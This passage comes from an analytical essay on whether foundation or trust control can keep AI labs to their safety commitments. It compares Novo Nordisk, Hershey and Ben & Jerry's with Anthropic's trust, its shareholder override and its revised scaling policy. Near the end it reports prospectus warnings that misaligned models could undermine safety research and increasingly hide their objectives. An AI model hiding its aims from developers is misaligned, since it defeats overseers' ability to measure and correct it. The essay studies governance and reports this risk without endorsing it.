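| Hershey (2002) | Hershey Trust | 77% | 32% | +45 points |

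The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk by holding all its Class A shares, which each have ten times as many votes as the publicly traded Class B shares. The foundation uses its dividends to make grants, so it has a large financial interest in the company.

Bosch, the German engineering company, separates ownership from voting. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes, so it is in effect an investor that has waived them. Industrietreuhand, a partnership whose members include former Bosch executives, votes in its place.

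The Chouinard family, who owned the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, made a similar split in 2022. They gave the voting stock, 2% of the shares, to the Purpose Trust and the other 98% to a nonprofit that spends the dividends from Patagonia on the environment. The family still guides the trust, which is too new to show how it will act without them.

### How long do foundation-owned companies last?

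Thomsen and colleagues studied 394 Danish companies controlled by foundations between 2003 and 2012, and compared them with about 50,000 others. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10% for other companies. Foundation-owned companies were also about half as likely to close or disappear in a merger, though they had no clear advantage over family-owned companies on this measure.

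The survival figures exaggerate the benefit because founders usually create a foundation late in life, often some 30 years after starting the business. Suppose 100 companies start, 20 last 30 years, and five of those 20 founders then set up foundations. All five foundation-owned companies have survived for 30 years, compared with 15 of the other 95, or 16%, even though the foundations played no part in their survival.

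Comparing only companies that had reached age 30 reduces this problem. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies in this group no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others. Some of the difference may still come from timing, since a company that comes under foundation ownership at 50 cannot have failed at 40.

Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Equity financed 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies. Fewer of their managers left, adjusting for the number employed. But this stability largely disappeared after a year of losses, when more managers left foundation-owned companies than family companies. Their boards seem to have been patient about growth but not about losses.

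Foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 on a 0-to-1 index of long-term behavior, compared with 0.46 for other companies. The difference came mainly from how the companies financed themselves. Large foundation-owned companies scored lower on investment than other large companies. This is clearer evidence that foundation-owned companies finance themselves cautiously than that they pursue ambitious long-term projects.

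Thomsen and colleagues did not test whether any of this improved performance, although they cite earlier research in which foundation-owned companies competed successfully with others. In theory, foundation ownership could help or hurt performance. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) explains that foundation boards may monitor managers less closely because they have weaker profit incentives, and that their companies may run short of capital. A long horizon could make up for these disadvantages in businesses that depend on research.

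Founders also choose foundation ownership for companies that suit it, so a company's patience may be a reason for that ownership rather than a result of it. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence.

Foundation ownership best suits companies that can pay for most of their growth from their own profits. AI labs have not grown this way. Anthropic raised about $117 billion from new shares in November 2026 alone. A foundation would have struggled to build such a lab without selling stock, and selling stock would have meant having to satisfy investors from the start.

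### Hershey's trustees try to sell

Milton Hershey gave nearly all his wealth to a charitable trust in 1918 to support a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the chocolate company he had founded. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reconstructs the episode.

Hershey stock made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion, so a few bad years at one company could have hurt the school. The founding deed gave the trustees full power over investments and did not require them to keep the company. The state attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to spread the trust's money more widely. When news of the planned sale broke on July 25, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

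Residents of Hershey feared for their jobs. Mike Fisher, the attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. On September 4 a judge blocked it temporarily because of the likely harm to workers and the local community. The judge also noted that the trust's income had always covered the school's expenses.

Two weeks later the trustees voted 10–7 to reject every bid, including one of $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. Their chairman had received death threats and was living with an armed guard. The share price fell by almost 12% the next day, to $65. The seven trustees who supported the sale later left the board. Pennsylvania changed its law so that if the attorney general objects to such a sale, the trustees must prove it is necessary.

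Klick and Sitkoff estimate from the share price that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. Because they studied only one company, they cannot tell whether investors expected better management or just a generous buyer. The trust would have received more money in either case.

The trustees had arguably kept to their purpose of supporting the school. Fisher and the court protected the town and its workers, whom the deed did not name as beneficiaries. The company still announced layoffs, plant closures and a new factory in Mexico in 2007.

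Public supervision kept the trust in control of Hershey, but partly for the benefit of people other than the children the trust served. An AI lab's trustees could face similar pressure if they slowed the lab and local officials cared more about jobs and tax revenue than about safety.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to push for commercial change. Novo Nordisk had appointed a new chief executive that August as it tried to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy. The company's board proposed adding a few new skills while keeping most directors. Its chair, Helge Lund, said in a statement that the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025).

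In his statement, Lund cited the Foundation's majority of votes as a reason to call a special shareholder meeting. Seven of the twelve directors, including Lund, chose not to stand again. The five who stayed were four employee representatives and Kasim Kutay, who runs the Foundation's investment company. On November 14, 24 days after the announcement, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen also chaired the Foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

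Sørensen said his job as chair was to help management "regain its competitive leadership" and to prepare for a successor, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. He also promised to look after all shareholders. BioSpace reported that he told investors the Foundation did not want to be so closely involved in the long run.

None of these stated reasons concerned patient safety or the old board's willingness to wait. The Foundation wanted a more competitive company. This was consistent with its charter, which gives it two main tasks: to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies' business and research, and to support scientific and humanitarian work. A stronger Novo Nordisk serves the first task directly and funds the second.

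Other shareholders owned 72% of the capital but had only 23% of the votes, so they could not have forced or prevented the change. The Foundation applied the commercial pressure itself. If an AI lab's controlling foundation feared that a rival was overtaking the lab, it could likewise replace a cautious board within a month.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

When Unilever bought the American ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Board members chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect that mission, but Unilever owned the company.

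In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Despite Unilever's objections, they refused to renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the brand in Israel. Gioino reports that seven US states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth over six months, though investors also disliked its attempt to buy a large consumer-health business during that time.

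Unilever responded in 2022 by selling Zinger the permanent right to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls. Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale (Fortune, 2022) but settled later that year. The ice cream stayed on sale where the directors had tried to withdraw it. Unilever also agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Fortune (2024).

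In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of blocking donations and silencing the company's views on Gaza, and later on Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a stake of just under 20%.

That same month, new rules limited directors to nine years on the Ben & Jerry's board. Mittal, who had joined in 2007, had to leave, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

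The owners said that changing the board would help the mission last. In a post quoted in BakeryandSnacks' *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry’s chair* (2026), Mittal called this "inverted logic", because the board existed to make the mission last. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that Magnum later accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal is suing both companies for defamation.

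In August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the merger agreement gave the directors certain powers over the company but no right to sue on its behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that these provisions were "in tension". The directors can still challenge the new rules on who may serve, and can sue in their own names for missed payments.

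The independent board still exists. Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors that month, as Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*. Its founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum in October, according to Neerman (2026) in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*. But the 2021 decision did not stand, and the directors who made it lost their seats. Fried and Reiter regard the case as a warning for AI labs.

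### Why some vote-holders kept control

The vote-holders at Novo Nordisk and Hershey kept control after their conflicts, while the original directors at Ben & Jerry's lost it. Four differences help explain this.

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey Trust | Ben & Jerry's independent board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own income | Dividends and other investments | Dividends and other investments | None of its own |
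| Purpose | Support the company, science and humanitarian work | Run a school | Protect a social mission and the brand |
| Outside supervisor | Danish Business Authority | Attorney general and a court | None |
| Power over the assets | Elects most of the company's board | Controls the company, but cannot freely sell it | Limited powers under a contract |

Control of the assets mattered most. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, so it could sell the brand's rights in Israel and then leave the dispute by spinning off its whole ice cream division. The Ben & Jerry's directors had only the authority their contract gave them. At Novo Nordisk, the foundation held the power, and the company's directors had to leave.

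An independent income lets a vote-holder pay for lawyers, staff and expert advice without asking the company it oversees. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, shows the danger of lacking such an income. In July 2026 it warned that its operations were at risk unless its funding resumed (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Magnum said it remained committed to providing the money.

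Novo Nordisk's managers cannot easily punish the Foundation by cutting its budget, but the Foundation depends on the company's dividends, so it has less to give away if the company performs badly. A vote-holder that must sometimes restrain its company would do better with a separate endowment, such as a broad portfolio of other companies' shares.

With a clear charter, everyone can know in advance what the vote-holder may do. Hershey's deed was clear about the school, but the town had come to assume that the trust would also protect its jobs. At Ben & Jerry's, the phrase "social mission" was vague enough to allow a long argument over whether it covered where to sell ice cream. A lab could reduce such disputes by naming specific decisions in the charter, such as releasing a model that has failed a particular test, although no list could cover every danger.

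Supervision gives outsiders a way to stop a board from abandoning its purpose, or to stop the owners from removing the board. Ben & Jerry's directors had no regulator to call on and, by Castel's reading, only a narrow right to go to court. Hershey shows that supervision has its own risk, since an elected supervisor may answer to voters who want something other than the trust's purpose. A specialist authority like Denmark's is probably less influenced by election campaigns, but it would need expert help to judge an AI lab's safety tests.

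Three conflicts are too few to show that these four conditions are enough, and the organizations had different jobs. Novo Nordisk's Foundation and the trust had to manage large investments, while Ben & Jerry's directors tried to impose a political decision that was expensive for the owner. The Foundation might also have met more resistance if it had used its votes to make Novo Nordisk less profitable.

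### Why survival is not restraint

Thomsen and colleagues treat survival as the ultimate measure of long-term success. But a safety commitment may require a lab to risk its survival by giving up a product or losing customers to a rival, or to close.

Longer horizons help with only part of this problem. Economists describe a manager's impatience with a discount rate, the percentage by which a gain loses value for each year it is delayed. At 10% a year, a gain of $100 in ten years is worth about $39 now, and at 20% it is worth about $16. A patient owner will therefore spend more to prevent an accident that would ruin the company in ten years. But if the accident would harm only the public, the company would lose nothing at any discount rate.

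A company's caution can also serve the wrong purpose. After the Second World War, the head of Hershey worried that swings in cocoa prices would hurt the schoolchildren who relied on the company's dividends. According to Klick and Sitkoff, the company rationed its chocolate instead of expanding to meet demand, and built 16 silos to store 64 million pounds of cocoa beans. It gave up sales to keep the school's income steady.

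Freeing a company from impatient shareholders does not ensure that it acts safely, as the case of Bosch shows. Bosch supplied engine-control software that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision. Its ownership structure had been in place for about half a century, and the people who held its votes had almost no claim on the profits. Even so, neither they nor the executives they oversaw noticed and stopped the misconduct in time.

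A foundation could do better if its charter required it to look for such harm and gave it staff to investigate and a right to see the company's tests. It would also need permission to let the company shrink or fail. Many industrial foundations are instructed to do nearly the opposite, because their founders created them to keep a business going. If an AI lab's foundation had to preserve the lab above all else, it could not easily agree to a halt that might destroy the lab.

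## Who can overrule or influence Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's Trust has no specialist supervisor like the Danish Business Authority. If its trustees break their own rules, the company can sue them, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The Trust's design also includes a way for shareholders to change its rules without the trustees' consent. Since the November 2026 listing, the founders have had most of the general shareholder votes.

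### How people become trustees

TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, looking for expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. The five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND.

Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, as the boards of many industrial foundations do. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Zinner reports that they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone. Co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so she learns about each candidate early and can object. The notice requirement gives the committee no veto, but Anthropic has also said that trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic".

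Only one of the original five, Neil Buddy Shah, is still a trustee. Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four trustees in October 2026:

- Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organization
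- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defense and technology

The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment as a trustee only that January. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions. But trustees who own no stock may still want to work for the company they oversee. Barring them from joining it for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove that temptation.

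Anthropic tells investors that the trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, yet none of the four has made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Governance expertise may be enough for choosing directors, which is the trustees' main job, but it is less suited to deciding whether those directors took a worrying test result seriously. Trustees who cannot judge the evidence themselves must rely on advisers or on Anthropic.

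The Trust also concentrates power in very few people. Any three of its four members can choose most of the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion, as well as the next trustees. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the job, but they could also help three trustees drop a fourth who disagrees with them.

### What trustees learn and what they can stop

Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. In an early version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to give the trustees the results of its risk tests promptly and a quarterly report on how it was carrying out the policy. It also gives them advance notice of "actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business", as quoted by TIME. According to loops, under the charter in force in early October 2026, these actions included transferring a sufficiently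 capable model or a majority of the shares.

The notice period can be short. In 2024 it was five calendar days for a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. That gives the trustees time to meet and contact the directors they elected, but hardly enough to investigate a complicated deal.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. For most decisions, it can do so only through its directors. It has a more direct veto over charter amendments that would reduce its own powers, because it is the only holder of Class T stock and Delaware law gives that class a vote on such amendments.

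Directors whom the Trust elects do not work for it. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that they owe shareholders the same duties as other directors do. During the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, partly because of those duties.

At a public benefit corporation, those duties allow a well-reasoned delay for safety. But they make it harder for the Trust's directors to disregard investors completely, which OpenAI's nonprofit directors were free to do.

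The Trust was also slow to appoint directors. It was due to gain the right to elect three of the five directors in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce until April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. The right to elect directors does little to protect a safety commitment until the trustees use it.

### The shareholders' override

In 2023, Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who advised on the Trust's design, described three ways to amend it. Trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. Trustees and directors could do the same until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could also act without the trustees. The lawyers called this last route a failsafe for an arrangement that Anthropic regarded as "a kind of modest experiment". The required majority was to grow over time so that the Trust would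 become harder to override as AI became more powerful.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices on AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the failsafe might make the Trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the size of the required majority or the Trust's full rules. If shareholders could easily remove the trustees' powers, trustees who expected to lose would avoid decisions that shareholders disliked, and shareholders might never need to use the failsafe. He thought Anthropic would have released the details if they had made the Trust look strong.

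He then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Changing the parts that protected the Trust required one of two kinds of shareholder approval:

- holders of 85% of the general votes, leaving out Class T and non-voting preferred stock
- separate approvals from the founders, holders of half of the earliest preferred stock (Series A), and holders of 75% of the votes of other voting preferred stock

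At least 75% of the board had to agree as well. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so a change would need the support of at least three of the four elected by the Trust. Stein-Perlman expected this rule to protect the Trust well against charter amendments once it had chosen most of the board. But shareholders might have had an easier route through the trust agreement, a separate document that was still secret. He wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form".

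Amazon and Google could not take part in such an override. Israel told TIME in 2024 that their non-voting shares would not count toward the required majority. Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, had no votes either, so Anthropic was using voting waivers well before its listing.

A voting waiver protects the Trust most directly by preventing Anthropic's largest outside investors from voting to weaken it, however much a safety delay costs them. But the waiver reduces the number of votes needed for an override, which gives more influence to everyone who can still vote.

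### What Anthropic has published

Anyone could get the 2024 charter from Delaware on request, but it answered only some of Stein-Perlman's questions. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still described the full details of the override as private. In early October, loops examined the latest charter and found no way for shareholders to override the Trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement.

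Anthropic published that agreement on October 26, about two years after Stein-Perlman asked for it. According to Rijo, the exhibits to its stock market filing include the agreements that govern the Trust and the Founder LLC, along with five charter and bylaw documents. Investors could therefore read the Trust's rules before they bought shares.

loops had also asked for a "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust appeared to be a party, since it might restrict whom the trustees could choose as directors. The exhibits that Rijo lists include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but none with that name. Private companies' voting agreements often end when they go public, so it may no longer matter.

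The filing also covers what would happen if Class T disappeared. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Its directors would then still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose, KSL reports, but no independent body would choose most of the directors.

### How the listing changes the sums

Anthropic replaced its charter at the listing, so the 85% threshold from 2024 may no longer apply. Applying it to the new share classes still shows how much Class F could change an override. The 2024 rule counted all stock with general votes except Class T and non-voting preferred stock, so its wording would include Class F.

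Class A has 49.9% of general votes, so its holders could not reach 85% alone. The Founder LLC has 50.1% and would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of Class A votes. But the founders also own about 21% of Class A. If they voted all of it together, they would need only about 62% of the remaining Class A votes.

| Votes that count toward 85% | Founders' share | Can other holders reach 85% without the founders? | Support the founders would need from other holders |
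|---|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class A | 61% | No | 62% |
| Class A only | 21% | No | 81% |
| Class A only, after the founders give away 80% of their stock | 4% | Yes, with 89% of their votes | 84% |

In the first two cases, the founders can block an override by voting against it. They lose that power in the third, which assumes that the charities receiving their stock vote independently. They would also lose it if Class F ended after they had donated their stock. Their donations could therefore let investors override the Trust, although 89% is a very high level of agreement to reach among thousands of shareholders.

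### Founders, employees and one board seat

After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This does not fit the 2024 rule, under which the founders would normally also need support from outside investors. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic changed the rule and gave a role to Class E, the employees' stock, which Anthropic says votes only on "certain limited matters".

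If the founders need the employees' consent, the staff can check both the founders and the trustees. They could refuse to help founders who wanted to weaken the Trust, which is plausible at a company where many people say they joined because of safety. They could also help founders remove trustees who had slowed the company too much. Anthropic's employees might only have to vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign before their board gave way in 2023.

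Money could influence that vote because employees also have ordinary stock and options, even though Class E pays nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025), a Harvard Law Review article, calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a lab's social mission. Employees lose Class E if they join a rival, so those who object to Anthropic's direction strongly enough to do so can no longer vote on the Trust. Those who stay also depend on the founders for their jobs.

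The Trust could also lose its board majority temporarily without being abolished. According to Zinner, one of the four directors it elects needs an additional approval. If someone withheld that approval and the seat stayed empty, the Trust would have elected only half of the directors, as was the case while Jay Kreps's old seat was vacant.

In 2024, Stein-Perlman worried that impatient investors would overrule the Trust, which was then the main danger. Under these arrangements, outside investors probably need the founders' help to overrule it, while the founders may need only their employees' support. The arrangements therefore protect the Trust better from the stock market than from Anthropic's own leaders, who may face the same commercial pressure from suppliers, staff and rivals.

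### Does an override make trustees moderate or timid?

Fried and Reiter (2026) defend the override, which they call a "kill switch", in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They studied "mission guardians", people whom investors did not choose but who can sacrifice investors' profits for a social purpose. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined such guardians with investors whose interests clearly conflicted with the mission.

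Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because a lab needs investors' money and its staff want their stock to rise. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may also do too much. A goal such as benefiting humanity is so broad that nobody can easily measure or reward success. If nobody can dismiss the guardians either, they have little reason to correct a bad judgment.

The two law scholars argue that guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed or endangered investors and set back their own cause. The override is meant to prevent this by making guardians consider how others will react. Fried told Gioino that if investors strongly dislike a plan, he expects "the guardians will back off". The trustees could still push Anthropic toward caution, but only within limits. Investors may also be more willing to fund a lab if they know they can end a disastrous experiment.

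The evidence for this argument is thin, since it comes from three companies, and one of them, Anthropic, has not yet gone through a public crisis of this kind. The lack of an override does not fully explain what happened at the other two. OpenAI's directors soon gave in to their staff, so they were hardly free to ignore everyone else. The paper's first page discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

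The opposite view is that an override takes away the trustees' power when the public most needs them to use it. Suppose shareholders would use the override only if a decision cost them more than 10% of the company's value. Trustees could safely support a delay that cost 2%, but not a halt that cost 50%. If the most dangerous model were also the most profitable, the trustees might be unable to stop it.

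Fried and Reiter accept much of this. They write that the kill switch makes guardians less able to pursue their mission and more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would help the public much, because competitors could take the business those labs gave up. Their case is strongest on protecting investors and avoiding misjudged interventions that backfire, but it gives much less reason to expect Anthropic to keep a very expensive safety commitment.

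Their paper also came out six months before Anthropic issued Class F. It assumes that investors can dismiss the guardians, but investors may now need the founders' support to do so. If so, trustees now have to consider what the founders will tolerate. This could let the trustees be more cautious, because the founders may accept losses that investors would not. The change would help least if the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe.

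Writing about OpenAI in 2023, Harvard corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita argued that AI labs need so much capital that even "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". In a podcast interview, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Tallarita and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas discussed Anthropic's filing and what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit, which the Trust's formal powers alone cannot guarantee.

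Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that he thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but he expected Anthropic's board to accept painful compromises if the company ran out of money. After its listing, Anthropic is unlikely to run out soon, so its trustees may have more freedom in the next year or two than when it next needs investors.

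## Have AI labs shielded from investor votes kept their safety commitments?

Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop training any model that it could not make safe enough, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. That month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company had refused to let the US military use them without restrictions. The same leaders were in charge when Anthropic withdrew the commitment and when it refused the military unrestricted use, and its largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, had no votes.

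### What would count as evidence

A lab may keep a safety commitment because keeping it is cheap, or because its investors are happy with it. Neither would be evidence for voting waivers. A decision supports them only if it meets three conditions:

- It cost the lab a lot of money, or a lot of ground to its rivals.
- Investors are known to have wanted a different decision.
- The control structure made a difference, for example because a trust used its votes, or because investors with ordinary votes would have replaced the directors.

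A broken commitment also does not show by itself whether a voting waiver worked. If a lab dropped a promise because investors wanted it to, even though they could not vote, the waiver failed at its main purpose. If the lab had some other reason, the waiver may have entirely prevented investors from influencing the decision and still left the public unprotected.

Labs also choose what to reveal, and they have much more reason to announce a cautious decision than to publicize a test they cut short. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

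### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In the 2024 version, it committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" under which Anthropic would stop training a model once it reached a certain capability level, unless the company could be certain the model would be safe.

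Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and made most of this conditional.

| | Before February 24, 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commitment | Not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | Keep current safeguards at least as strong, and publish goals and risk reports |
| Effect of rivals' behavior | None | Determines whether Anthropic must delay |
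| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its safeguards fall short | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

The new promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so if rivals were six months behind, it could last about six months at most. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

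Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the old promise before keeping it required any sacrifice.

Some commitments still apply regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly.

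Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it published its reasons with the new text. It was free to revise the promise, but a promise to stop under dangerous conditions is worth little if the company can withdraw it as those conditions approach.

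### The board's and the Trust's part

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. If the same rule governed the February revision, the trustees could comment on it but not block it. The published policy does not record what the trustees advised or how the directors voted. Semafor quotes one board member defending the new approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

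The directors chosen by the Trust were probably still a minority at the time, and Anthropic announced their majority two months later. Investors elected only one director, so they could not have forced the change through the board.

The policy also gives the trustees a power beyond electing directors. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Trust. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, points out that the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if the decision rests partly on "marginal risk". This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The policy itself requires this approval only when the argument plays "a major role" in the decision.

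Anthropic's trustees can reject "our rivals are doing it anyway" as a reason, which is close to the power a safety-minded trust should have. But Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every new model, so the trustees' approval might come after the model is on sale. The board could also remove the approval requirement after only consulting them. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April 2 and July 8.

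Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Version 3.0 leaves most such decisions to Dario Amodei and one employee. The Trust's directors could step in only after learning of a problem and deciding that it was serious enough.

### Did investors or rivals cause the change?

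Anthropic blamed competition. Firstpost quoted Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders who now control Class F, as saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". He thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

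An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose three labs each create a 2% chance of catastrophe, or about 6% in total. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4%. If the paused lab's customers and researchers move to its rivals and raise the risk from each to 3%, the total stays at about 6%, and the paused lab has lost income and influence without reducing the risk. If the rivals' safeguards are so weak that the risk from each rises to 4%, the pause raises the total to about 8%.

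Nobody can measure these percentages, so a lab that wants to continue can easily convince itself that its rivals are dangerous enough to justify continuing. Every other lab can use the same argument. In the example, all three might refuse to pause alone and leave the risk at 6%, even if each would pause if the others did too.

A voting waiver has no effect on competition from other labs. Anthropic's competitors would have been just as close behind in February 2026 if its founders had held every vote and every share. None of the reasons Anthropic gave for the change concerned its investors.

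Still, pressure from rivals and pressure to earn revenue overlap. A lab that needs customers to pay its large computing bills has more to fear from falling behind. The new policy is also closer to what a profit-minded investor would have wanted, because it removes the promise most likely to interrupt growth. The decision alone therefore cannot show whether the people who made it were thinking about rivals, revenue or both.

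A lab's lobbying may be better evidence of its motives. A lab that would slow down if its rivals did should welcome rules that bind them all, while one that mainly wants to protect its revenue should resist such rules. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties judge the safety of all leading developers' systems, and it has said publicly that effective government involvement is "both necessary and achievable". But the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accuses it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. If that is true, competition explains less of the February change, although a company can support regulation in general and honestly object to a particular bill.

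### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

By October 2026, Anthropic had written a prospectus for potential shareholders. Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out "Pacing the Frontier", a deliberate slowing of the most advanced AI, unless the whole industry takes part. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

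In the same document, Anthropic gives unusually severe warnings, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's models already write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine that work. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

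Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The founders whom Anthropic has protected from shareholders therefore consider the danger very large, yet they plan to keep up with competitors and do not intend to pause alone, even with a majority of general votes. They may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but investors' votes are clearly not the only obstacle to a pause.

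Anthropic's warning that it may make decisions against shareholders' financial interests is compatible with its stated plan not to slow down alone. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that the company misled them, which gives its leaders more freedom to accept lower returns, but it does not commit them to doing so.

### The November statement

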